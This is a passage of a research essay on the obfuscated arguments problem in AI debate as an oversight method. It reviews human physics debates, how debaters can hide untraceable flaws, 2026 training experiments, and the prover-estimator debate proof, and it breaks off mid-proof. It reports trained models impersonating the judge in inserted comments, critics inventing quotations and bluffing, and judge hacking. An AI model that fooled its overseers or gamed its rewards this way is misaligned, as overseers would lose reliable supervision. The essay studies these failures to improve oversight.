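Obfuscated arguments in debate don't show that every oversight method has the same problem. Reading a model's internals could reveal that its answer is wrong without locating the error. Nobody has shown that this works reliably on questions people can't check, but its difficulties differ from those of a debater searching for a flaw.

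Where other oversight methods share the problem, switching to them from debate may not help, and using several methods together may help less than it seems. The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that tend to be wrong together.

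## Whether training would produce debaters that obfuscate

Obfuscated arguments do little harm if trained debaters never use them. For training to teach a model to win with them, four things would have to be true:

1. A debater can build such arguments for most false claims, and not only for special ones like "RSA-2048 is prime".
2. Training leads debaters to the tactic.
3. The judge accepts the arguments.
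4. The arguments earn a debater more than honest ones would.

### The physics debates

The main evidence that training might produce debaters that obfuscate comes from debates between people. In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues held debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

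The dishonest debaters kept finding ways around the rules. At first they dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. When new rules tied each round to a single claim, they exploited ambiguous phrases such as "the iceberg". Cross-examination made ambiguity harder to exploit, and the next problem was arguments too big for either debater to understand.

Nobody had taught the debaters this tactic. Barnes, for example, ran into it while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer from Bernoulli's principle, which says that a moving fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. The principle seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and higher pressure squirts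 water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step failed.

Barnes and Christiano then built such arguments deliberately, for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could do this for every physics question they were studying, and the only way to find the flaw was to check every claim. But when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that they had made up a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them. She was pessimistic, but did not think they had shown this in a way that should necessarily convince others.

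Ngo replied in January 2021 that the puzzles were a poor guide to debates on subjects the debaters know thoroughly. The puzzles are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with physics PhDs. Someone who can solve a puzzle by one method often can't evaluate another method, which is consistent with Barnes's trouble with the pipes. Ngo thought experts might be able to refute the misleading arguments after only a few weeks of practice on everyday physics.

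He also pointed out that the debaters could not appeal to empirical predictions. Running water through two pipes and measuring how far it went would have settled the debate without locating the flaw. The researchers had chosen their questions to test explanations. They had trouble with one about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

Both of Ngo's points weaken the evidence but don't eliminate it. A very capable model debating everyday physics would be more like his well-practised experts than like Barnes with the pipes. But it might be in Barnes's position on research questions at the limit of its understanding, some of which can't be tested quickly. In 2025, Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

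### Building the arguments

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for an obfuscated argument, the debater keeps adding subclaims that are probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater wrongly answers that moving a factory will lower a company's costs. It claims that shipping is cheaper from the new site, and that if shipping is cheaper, total costs will fall. To support the claim about shipping, it adds that most customers live closer to the new site, and so on. An opponent that knows only that the conclusion is wrong can't tell which of these claims to attack.

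In a June 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called it "definitely plausible" that the recipe does not work for arbitrary claims. She thought it might fail under "relatively weak assumptions" about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

The comment doesn't state those assumptions, but the factory example suggests one, which is that the honest debater's reason for rejecting the conclusion also shows where the argument fails. Suppose both debaters know that costs will rise because wages at the new site are twice as high. The honest debater can then say that costs will rise even if shipping is cheaper, and attack the second claim. By contrast, the calculation that proves RSA-2048 is not prime doesn't indicate what its factors are.

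The dishonest debater will therefore look for an argument that avoids what its opponent knows. But its claims still have to add up to lower total costs, so it must include wages somewhere, in a way the honest debater won't recognize as the weak point.

Imperfect knowledge of where the flaw is can help the honest debater a lot. Suppose an argument has one false branch and the debate splits it in half ten times. An honest debater that guesses at each split finds the flaw in one debate out of 1,024. If it picks the correct half 90% of the time, it finds the flaw in about 35% of debates. At 99%, it finds the flaw in about 90% of them. With thirty splits, the 35% falls to 4% and the 90% falls to 74%. The recipe therefore works best when the debaters know almost nothing about where the flaw is, or when the argument is very deep.

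### Finding them by gradual training

A proof that debate is sound has to cover every strategy a dishonest debater could follow, including ones that training would never discover. For example, some string of twenty letters might make a particular AI judge accept anything. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings, so a model trying them at random would not find it.

Real training is a more limited search. Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, in which a model improves by debating a copy of itself. Developers would probably start with a pretrained model, which has already learned a lot by predicting text. After each batch of debates, gradient descent makes the winning side's moves slightly more likely. This training can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally.

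This may be enough to produce obfuscation, because a model doesn't have to know the recipe. When defending a wrong answer, it can write a long, plausible argument, much as Barnes did with Bernoulli's principle. Some of these arguments will lose because the opponent can point out their flaws. Those with flaws that nobody can find will win, so training will make such arguments more common.

Longer arguments may also earn a dishonest debater more reward. If the opponent can only guess where the flaw is, the debater escapes detection half the time after one split, three-quarters of the time after two and seven-eighths after three. Training could then lead a model to deep obfuscation in small steps, because each step would be rewarded.

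But a half-built obfuscated argument may not persuade the judge, and then training wouldn't reward the model for moving towards a complete one. After one split of the RSA-2048 argument, the judge can't check the claim that the number has no prime factor below some enormous X. The dishonest debater needs about a thousand splits to reach a range small enough to test. A pretrained model can already give honest explanations, which may start winning much sooner.

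Barnes and colleagues had the opposite concern, that a model may have trouble learning to be honest if the judge prefers a completely honest debater but does not reliably reward one that is more honest than before. A reader replied that when a debate ends because someone is caught in a lie, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first, so telling fewer lies improves a debater's chance of winning. This reasoning applies only to lies that an opponent can expose, which excludes obfuscated arguments.

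In a July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that training would tend to produce it. They infer this from the human debates, where it emerged naturally. Those debates show that intelligent players who want to win can find the tactic, but people found it by thinking about the game, and gradient descent may not lead to the same tactic.

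Debaters may also learn cruder tricks before they learn to obfuscate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems. They think judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right, is probably the default result unless developers restrict the debaters. If a long, harsh critique is enough to win, a debater doesn't need to build an argument with an untraceable flaw. Barnes and Christiano similarly noted that obfuscation was less obviously useful in free-form debates between people, because a dishonest debater already had many other tactics. Obfuscation may therefore become more useful as developers block the easier tricks, as it did when the rules of the physics debates improved.

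Researchers could test whether training leads to obfuscation by collecting debates in which a wrong answer won and asking a copy of the losing debater to find the flaw in the winning argument. If the copy usually can, the debate failed for some other reason, such as a biased judge. If it can't, but someone with access to a full solution can, the argument was probably obfuscated. Irving wrote in 2025 that most experiments since the original ones had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to see more debates with human participants and more datasets designed to probe it.

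### What one copy can hide from another

A dishonest debater has an easier task if it alone knows where the flaw in its argument is, because it can then steer the debate away from that part. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving answered that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics and similar computing power, as they would if one model played both sides. If the opponent can also see the debater's thoughts or context, he thinks the debater should not be able to hide things from it.

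Access to the debater's thoughts matters because one copy of a model can have information that another copy lacks. Suppose one copy generates a random password in its private notes, then writes a function that gives full access to anyone who enters a password with a particular hash (a scrambled value computed from the password). The other copy can read the code and flag a possible back door, but it can't work out the password. If it can read the notes, it can give the password to the judge, who can test it.

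The experiments by Kenton and colleagues met only part of this condition. One model learned to play both the solver and the critic, so the two had the same abilities, but neither could see the other's private reasoning.

Irving said that the argument fails if the debater is stronger than its opponent, or a very different model. A developer who uses last year's model to criticize this year's therefore loses the protection, because the newer model may build arguments that it can navigate but its critic can't. Using two copies also gets harder to justify if developers train them separately, because one may learn things that the other doesn't.

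If both debaters have the same knowledge, a dishonest debater can't steer its opponent away from the branches that contain the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because neither of them knows which branches those are. It has to rely on its opponent guessing wrong. In a large enough argument the opponent probably will, so shared knowledge doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

### What the judge would accept

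The honest arguments in the physics debates show why a judge might accept a dishonest argument. In Barnes and Christiano's two half-finished trees of about 30 claims each, the largest disagreement over a claim at the end of a branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%.

So the dishonest critic only had to say that each claim was slightly less certain than the honest debater made it sound. A judge who thinks a claim is 97% likely to be true is closer to the critic's 96% than to the honest debater's 100%. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 29%, so a critic can cast serious doubt on a correct conclusion by raising a small doubt about each claim it depends on.

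An honest critic of an obfuscated argument, like a critic of a long true argument, can raise only small doubts, so a judge who learns to ignore such doubts will accept both kinds of argument.

Judges may be better at spotting suspicious arguments in fields they know something about. Barnes told Filan that a mechanics argument that worked through all the forces might look fishy to her, because arguments about energy are usually simpler. She would have no sense of what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. Debate judges are usually closer to her position in quantum physics, since developers use debate for questions the judge can't evaluate alone.

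### What obfuscation pays

In the physics debates, the dishonest side had to defend the wrong answer. The debates therefore show that obfuscation can beat other ways of defending a wrong answer, but not that a debater free to choose its answer would do better by choosing the wrong one.

Suppose a model knows the correct answer to a question and wins 80% of the time when it argues for it. If it could win 65% of the time with an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer, training would still favour the correct answer. But if judges were so wary of long arguments that the correct answer won only half the time, and the obfuscated argument won more often than that, training would favour the wrong answer.

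Training could also go wrong if the judge can't distinguish the two arguments, because both may then win equally often and true answers would earn no more reward than false ones. Any small bias in the judge, such as a preference for optimistic answers, could then decide what the model learns. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* warns that learning through debate can become disproportionately less accurate when the judge is not fully reliable.

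The scoring rule affects these incentives. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever's probability was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score each debater by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave the actual outcome and the probability their opponent gave it. Using natural logarithms, over 100 such claims the dishonest debater gains about 2 points in total from the 98 that are true and loses about 10.6 on the two that are false, so honesty scores better over many claims.

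This remedy works only if the honest debater finds false claims often enough for the penalty to matter. If an obfuscated argument has one false claim among 1,024 and the honest debater can only guess which one it is, the dishonest debater receives the large penalty in about one in 1,024 debates. In the others, the dishonest debater gains a little by sounding more certain.

Another of their rules can make the problem worse. A debater must give up a small part of its score to choose which branch to examine next. The rule is meant to stop a dishonest debater from wasting time on irrelevant branches. An honest debater that knows where a flaw is will regain the lost points when it exposes the flaw. But against an obfuscated argument, it may lose points in every round and never find a flaw.

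A debater can also benefit from the judge's ignorance without lying. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simple game in which debaters know every relevant fact but can reveal only a limited number to the judge. Each debater gives a numerical answer, and the answer closer to the judge's final belief wins.

Suppose someone has tossed eleven fair coins, and the question is how likely it is that the number of heads is odd. The debaters can see all the coins, and each may reveal five. If the number is odd, the true answer is 100%. But even after seeing ten coins, the judge still believes the chance is 50%, because the last coin could make the total odd or even. So a debater who answers 50% beats one who tells the truth. If each debater could reveal all eleven coins, the honest one could prove its answer and win.

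Kovařík and Carey also find that debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall when they are losing. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about it winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

Developers have more control over a debater's rewards than over what it knows, because they choose how to reward it when neither side can find the flaw in an argument. Under the original rules of recursive debate, the dishonest debater wins in that case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the dishonest debater gets almost no reward.

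## What trained debaters have done so far

Until recently, researchers tested debate mainly on people and on models not trained to win. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako wrote that nobody had published an experiment in which language models learned to debate through reinforcement learning, with a weaker model as the judge. The nearest work was from 2024, when Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on reading questions with a simpler method and found that judges became more accurate. Two teams ran such experiments in the summer of 2026, and others tried substitutes for training that needed fewer resources.

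### A small gain that lasts

In the Google DeepMind experiments that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and her critic Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. It voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and the judge could solve about 67% of them. Alice started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

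The researchers compared debate with two kinds of training that left Bob out. In one, the judge read Alice's solution alone. In the other, a program checked her answer against the true one, which shows roughly how well training could go if supervision were perfect. On problems kept out of training, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the judge's supervision and perfect supervision:

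(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is less precise than it looks, because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's accuracy were 73.7%, the low end of its 95% interval, the percentage would fall to 23%. The figure for true answers comes from a single training run, and if it were 75.9%, the low end of its interval, the percentage would rise to about 66%.

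More importantly, with the judge alone, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her rewards kept rising. A developer would normally have no true answers to compare against, so they could not tell when to stop training. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

When Alice had no opponent, she fooled the judge by inserting comments into her solutions that were made to look as if the judge or Bob had written them. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not develop this trick when Bob was present to attack her solutions.

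Making her argument easier to check did not have the same effect. In another test without Bob, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps so the judge could go through them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster than before. The researchers suspect the format interfered with the mathematics.

A smaller project, published in July, trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on competition problems with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Training with debate produced more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training with true answers. When the researchers switched to a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods no longer differed clearly. That judge could recognise nearly every correct solution at the start.

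These results come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into the prompts for the judge alone. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the model had largely mastered the problems before training began. They think this is why the researchers limited how long the model could reason.

### What the critics learned

In the July project, the critic learned to criticize proposals in harsh, emotive language, calling them incomplete or insufficient whether or not they were correct. In longer debates, it first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. As a result, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

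The proposals still improved because the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that receive more reward than the average of the eight. If the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions but 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive three times as much reward on average, so the model learns to produce more of them. Improvement would stop if the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted correct solutions no more often than wrong ones.

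Something like this happened at Google DeepMind when Bob had no word limit. His critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. To prevent this, the researchers limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

Even under the limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge recognise a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". He also pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning and quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because he earned more whenever Alice earned less. When the researchers weakened the judge by barring it from reasoning at length, Bob routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

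In one run, Bob had instructions for what to do if he could not find an error, which is the situation an obfuscated argument creates. He was told not to concede, since mistakes are hard to isolate, but to tell the judge which part of the solution to examine most closely. He was still just as aggressive and pedantic as in the other runs.

A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may suppress useful critiques along with the bluster. Letting Alice reply is another way to restrain Bob. When she could reply, the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary judge did with a single critique. Her replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

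Unlike the dishonest side in the physics debates, Alice could choose her answer, so her training shows whether debate rewards correct answers. In one test, the researchers instructed her to give wrong answers. At first she did, and she sometimes revealed the instruction by saying, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as before.

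On these problems, a correct answer earned more reward than a wrong one with a persuasive defence. This supports the optimists, though Brown-Cohen and Kenton call it a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

### Whether the critic needs training

The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model judged the exchanges. The researchers then looked at which solution scored highest out of ten, which gives an idea of what training against the same judge would reward. Each question required about 52,500 pieces of writing and cost about $500, so the main tests covered only 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

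On the programming questions, picking the solutions that the judge liked best raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Replies also helped with the puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs. Overall, showing the judge the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one usually added little.

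One transcript shows how loosely a damaging critique can be connected to the truth. The problem asked how many steps a random walk on a star-shaped network takes on average to visit every point, and the proposed program used a wrong formula. A weak critique reported that the formula matched in some small cases, which left the judge thinking the program was probably right. According to a stronger critique, the correct figure for a centre with two arms of length one was 4, while the formula gave 6, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero.

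The correct figure is 5. The first step reaches the end of one arm, the second returns to the centre, and from there the walk takes three more steps on average to reach the other end. The critique was right that the formula fails, but it won with a miscalculation that the judge did not catch.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that a critic does need training. In early tests with critics that did not learn, debate did no better than the judge alone, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Both findings could be right, because a fixed critic has fixed blind spots that a long training run may expose even if choosing among ten solutions does not. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once proposers have learned to exploit an ordinary one.

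### When a judge can use a critic

A critic also needs a judge who can use what it says. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics to their earlier tests on code and puzzles, again without training the models. The tests now covered eight combinations of a subject, a stronger debater and a weaker judge. To measure the critic's effect, they averaged the judge's accuracy on correct answers with its accuracy on wrong ones. The critic raised this average by about 6 to 14 percentage points in five combinations and made no clear difference in the other three.

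The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, showed no clear gain on code or mathematics. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability, which varies by subject. Below that level, judges summarised the critic's argument instead of checking it, or made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

The evidence for a threshold is thin. It comes from few pairs of models, and on code the two judges that gained nothing had critics no better than themselves at spotting wrong answers, which could explain the result without a threshold. One of the five gains depends on the comparison. On mathematics, the judge gpt-oss-20B did better with a debate than with a one-sided defence, but just as well when it saw only the proposed solution.

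Judges above the threshold often just followed the critic. One judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labeled correctly) of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Part of the drop is because the critic tended to make mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping a stronger model's opinion. That works while the critic is trying to be accurate, but would fail against one that had learned to bluff like Bob.

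The debate researcher Julian Michael objected in a comment on the results that the set-up was "a scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. The researchers accepted the description and said they planned to train debaters in both kinds of game.

Human judges may respond to debate differently from AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from one side alone did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The gain for people is large,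 but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues had wanted their judges to be more than 90% accurate.

Letting a judge check a few facts can make it easier to fool. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argued about invented countries that the judge had never read about. The dishonest debater fooled the stronger of two judges in 1.9% of debates with no fact checks and in 8.8% with one. In some of the new mistakes, the fact-checking model had wrongly marked an honest statement as false. In others, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement and gave the dishonest debater credit for it.

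### A first try at splitting claims

None of these debates splits a claim into subclaims and then examines one of them further. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated arguments problem does not directly apply to their format. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did train models to split claims, using prover-estimator debate. In this format, one model breaks a claim into subclaims, the other gives each subclaim a probability, and the first then picks one to examine further. The questions were about long reading passages. Both debaters started from Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards. Much stronger commercial models checked the final subclaims.

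Guan and Hou write that the debaters "converge to degenerate strategies", but their measurements mostly show that the models learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's rewards stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The researchers updated the prover only every fifth round, so it had at most twenty updates in a hundred rounds. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave them probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

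Guan and Hou argue that the cause is structural, and that a game can reward honesty in theory even if gradient descent can't find the honest strategy. This is a serious possibility, but experiments on models this weak can't test it, and Guan and Hou list model size among the study's limitations. They also acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow, built no questions with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Hiding a flaw among several subclaims would in any case require a prover that can write coherent ones.

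### Crude tricks and hidden flaws

None of these researchers reported an obfuscated argument. The debaters cheated with bluster, invented quotations and impersonation, which a careful reader could have dismissed. Optimists could take this as a sign that obfuscation is rare in practice.

In the trained debates, the worst cheating came from the critics, the models that attack a proposed solution. They have less use for obfuscation than the proposer, who gains from a flaw that nobody can find. The critics came to dominate the debates, and in the July project the judge's growing errors were mostly rejections of correct solutions. Such errors weaken a protocol's completeness, whereas obfuscated arguments threaten its soundness. While critics can win through sheer insistence, a proposer has little chance to discover that an untraceable flaw would help it win.

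Another reason a model will probably learn cruder tricks first, such as writing in capital letters, is that they work on every question. An obfuscated argument has to suit its question, since its subclaims must look plausible for that answer. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team trained on a fifth of the problems, the model learned to please the judge faster, but its mathematics carried over less well to new problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. These experiments ended too early to show what the model would learn once developers had blocked the capitals.

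Obfuscation is also hard in competition mathematics. A solution is usually short enough for Bob to check every step before he writes his critique, so he doesn't have to guess where the error is.

The flaw closest to being unfindable appeared in one of Arcadia Alignment's programming questions. A program had to find the cheapest mix of two machines for a given output. It was written on the assumption that buying more of the second machine would make the total cost fall and then rise, so it compared two options and discarded everything beyond the more expensive one. Even the strongest critique failed to produce an input that broke the program, and picking the most damaging critiques reduced accuracy on this question.

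But a small input does break the program. Suppose a factory has to process 9 items. The first machine handles 6 items and costs $3, and the second handles 3 and costs $1. The total cost is $6 with none of the second machine, $4 with one, $5 with two and $3 with three. The program compares $4 with $5, discards the last option and answers $4, but the correct answer is $3. The critic had already identified the faulty assumption and lacked only an example. The bug was an ordinary one, and the critic was weak, as the researchers had turned off its private reasoning to save money.

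One result from Google DeepMind fits obfuscation better. The researchers trained Bob, the critic, separately, with rewards based on the true answers. Bob learned to tell whether a solution was right but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. This could happen if Bob could detect a wrong answer without being able to locate the error. It could also happen if the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider the likely explanation. They did not study these critiques in detail, so nobody knows how often Bob had found the error. Finding it would not always have been enough, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number.

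In the main experiment, debate's peak accuracy was 2.6 percentage points below that of training with true answers, which puts a rough limit on how much harm obfuscation did. The gap also includes any effects of the judge's other mistakes and the restrictions on Bob, so the part due to untraceable flaws is probably smaller. Optimists can fairly say that obfuscation was not a serious obstacle to training on competition mathematics, but the result is much weaker evidence about questions on which the debaters themselves cannot check every step.

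Irving commented under his post with Brown-Cohen that experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and his complaint also applies to the 2026 experiments. If 5% of questions led to an obfuscated argument, a test with 28 questions would miss the problem about a quarter of the time. Selecting among ten attempts is even worse at finding rare behaviour. If a model obfuscates once in a thousand attempts, ten attempts will include an example about 1% of the time, whereas a long training run could come across the tactic and reinforce it. The larger experiments produced enough debates to catch even a rare problem, but when a wrong answer won, the researchers did not check whether the critic could have found the flaw.

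## What can be guaranteed when nobody can find the flaw

Under the usual rules of debate, a critic that knows an answer is wrong but can't say where the flaw is will lose. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) proposes testing the defender on similar problems with known answers, but this works only for some problems. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in June 2025, the critic only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to contain a flaw, rather than find it.

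This is the leading guarantee against obfuscated arguments, though a partial one. Its designers corrected the proof in July 2026.

### One round

The prover is the debater that argues for an answer, and the estimator is its opponent. Suppose the prover claims that a drug lowers blood pressure. Both sides agree that the claim is true if more than half of the drug's twelve trials found a benefit. Eight did, so the claim is true. The estimator starts by giving the claim a 60% chance of being true.

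A round then has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. Here it says "too low".
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, one for each trial, and the estimator gives each a probability.
3. The judge works out what those probabilities imply for the claim and compares the result with the 60%. If the prover named the right direction, it gains in proportion to the gap. If it named the wrong one, it loses in proportion. If it said "about right", it neither gains nor loses.
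4. The prover picks a trial whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the next round is about that trial.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, the claim is simple enough for the judge to decide, and the judge's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this verdict, so the prover can't tailor the evidence to the branch it chose.

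The prover can also win an opening prize, worth one point in this example. A random draw comes up "true" with the probability the estimator gave the original claim, and the prover wins if the draw matches its answer. If the estimate is 60% and the prover answered "true", it gets 0.6 points on average.

### A false claim with a hidden flaw

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, and as far as either debater can tell, each is equally likely to be the false one.

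The estimator has run the quick test for primes, so it gives the original claim a 0% chance of being true, and the prover can't win the opening prize. The estimator then gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false.

The estimator's probabilities must also reflect the fact that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were true and the number was prime, and the prover could profit from the contradiction. The rules therefore let the estimator's probability for one subclaim depend on the answers to the others. Barnes and Christiano had a similar rule in 2020 for an honest debater who knows that two claims can't both be true but doesn't know which one is false. That debater could call the first claim 50% likely and the second impossible if the first is true.

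The prover picks a range and bets on whether the estimator's estimates are too low or too high. Suppose the estimator gives 90% to subclaims that are true nine times out of ten. A prover that always says "too low" gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, because the estimate was 10 points too low, and loses 0.9 when it is false, because the estimate was 90 points too high. On average it gains nothing, and always saying "too high" does no better.

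If the prover splits its chosen range into ten smaller ones, the estimator gives each a 1% chance of containing the factor. With q subclaims in each split, the estimator's error is usually 1/q in the first round and 1/q² in the second. The prover's average gain stays at zero however high the stakes are, even if nobody finds the flaw.

This works because the prover knows no more than the estimator about where the factor is. A prover with good reason to suspect the third range could profit by betting that the estimate for it was too high. The estimator therefore has to use any clue that the prover could use.

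The designers prove that a suitable estimator exists for every prover. They begin with an estimator that gives every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. They then look for a test simple enough for the prover to run that distinguishes answers drawn from those probabilities from the true answers. If they find one, they adjust the probabilities to shrink the difference and look again. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test can detect more than a small difference, so the prover can gain very little from its bets.

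Nobody can carry out this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The procedure shows that a good estimator exists and gives an upper bound on the size needed, but training still has to find one. The designers recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against a strong opponent. Guan and Hou tried this on a small scale, but their models were too weak to show whether it works.

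### A true claim and a dishonest estimator

An estimator can also lie by doubting a true claim. When it gives the drug a 60% chance of working, an honest prover loses 0.4 points of the opening prize on average. But the estimator then has to give probabilities for the twelve trials. Honest probabilities would imply that the drug works, contradicting the 60%, so the estimator has to understate the chance that some of the trials found a benefit.

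The size of the error the estimator must make on a single trial depends on the argument. Here, the claim fails if two of the eight favourable trials are actually unfavourable, since six out of twelve is not more than half. The estimator can divide the eight trials into four pairs and give each pair a 10% chance that both its trials are unfavourable, with no two pairs unfavourable at once. Its probability for each favourable trial is then off by 10 points, and its probability that the drug works is off by 40. No arrangement creates more doubt with errors that small, so to hide a 40-point lie about the drug, the estimator must be wrong about at least one trial by 10 points or more.

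The ratio of 40 to 10 is the argument's ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ × e, no matter how the estimator links those errors. When two-thirds of the studies are favourable and the majority determines the conclusion, ρ is about 4, whether there are 12 studies or 1,200.

The rules multiply the stakes by ρ each round. With ρ = 4, the opening prize is worth one point, the round that splits the claim into trials is worth four, and the final check of a single trial is worth sixteen. Suppose the estimator falsely reports 60%. If it then reports the trials truthfully, the prover gains 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points. If it instead gives trial estimates consistent with the 60%, the prover picks a trial that is off by 10 percentage points, the judge looks it up, and the prover gains 16 × 0.1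 = 1.6 points. Either way, the estimator loses 1.6 points for a lie that saved it 0.4, so it does better to report truthfully from the start.

The 2025 version of the proof defined stability differently, and its definition left a gap because it covered only estimators whose probability for each subclaim was nearly right whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. For example, an estimator might give a 5% chance that all twelve trials were unfavourable together. Its estimates for the other favourable trials are correct if the first trial comes up favourable, but completely wrong if the first comes up unfavourable, which happens only 5% of the time. The old definition did not cover this estimator, even though its overall probability for each favourable trial was off by no more than 5 percentage points.

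Linked errors like these also break the old requirement that the conclusion's error be smaller than the subclaims' errors, since the conclusion in this example is also off by 5 points. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability and accounts for the worst possible links between errors. It also lets errors grow from one level to the next, as long as the stakes grow at the same rate.

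### What the proof covers

Suppose the debate splits a claim d times, into q subclaims each time, and the final stake is one point. The opening prize is then worth 1/ρ^(d+1) points. The corrected proof has two parts:

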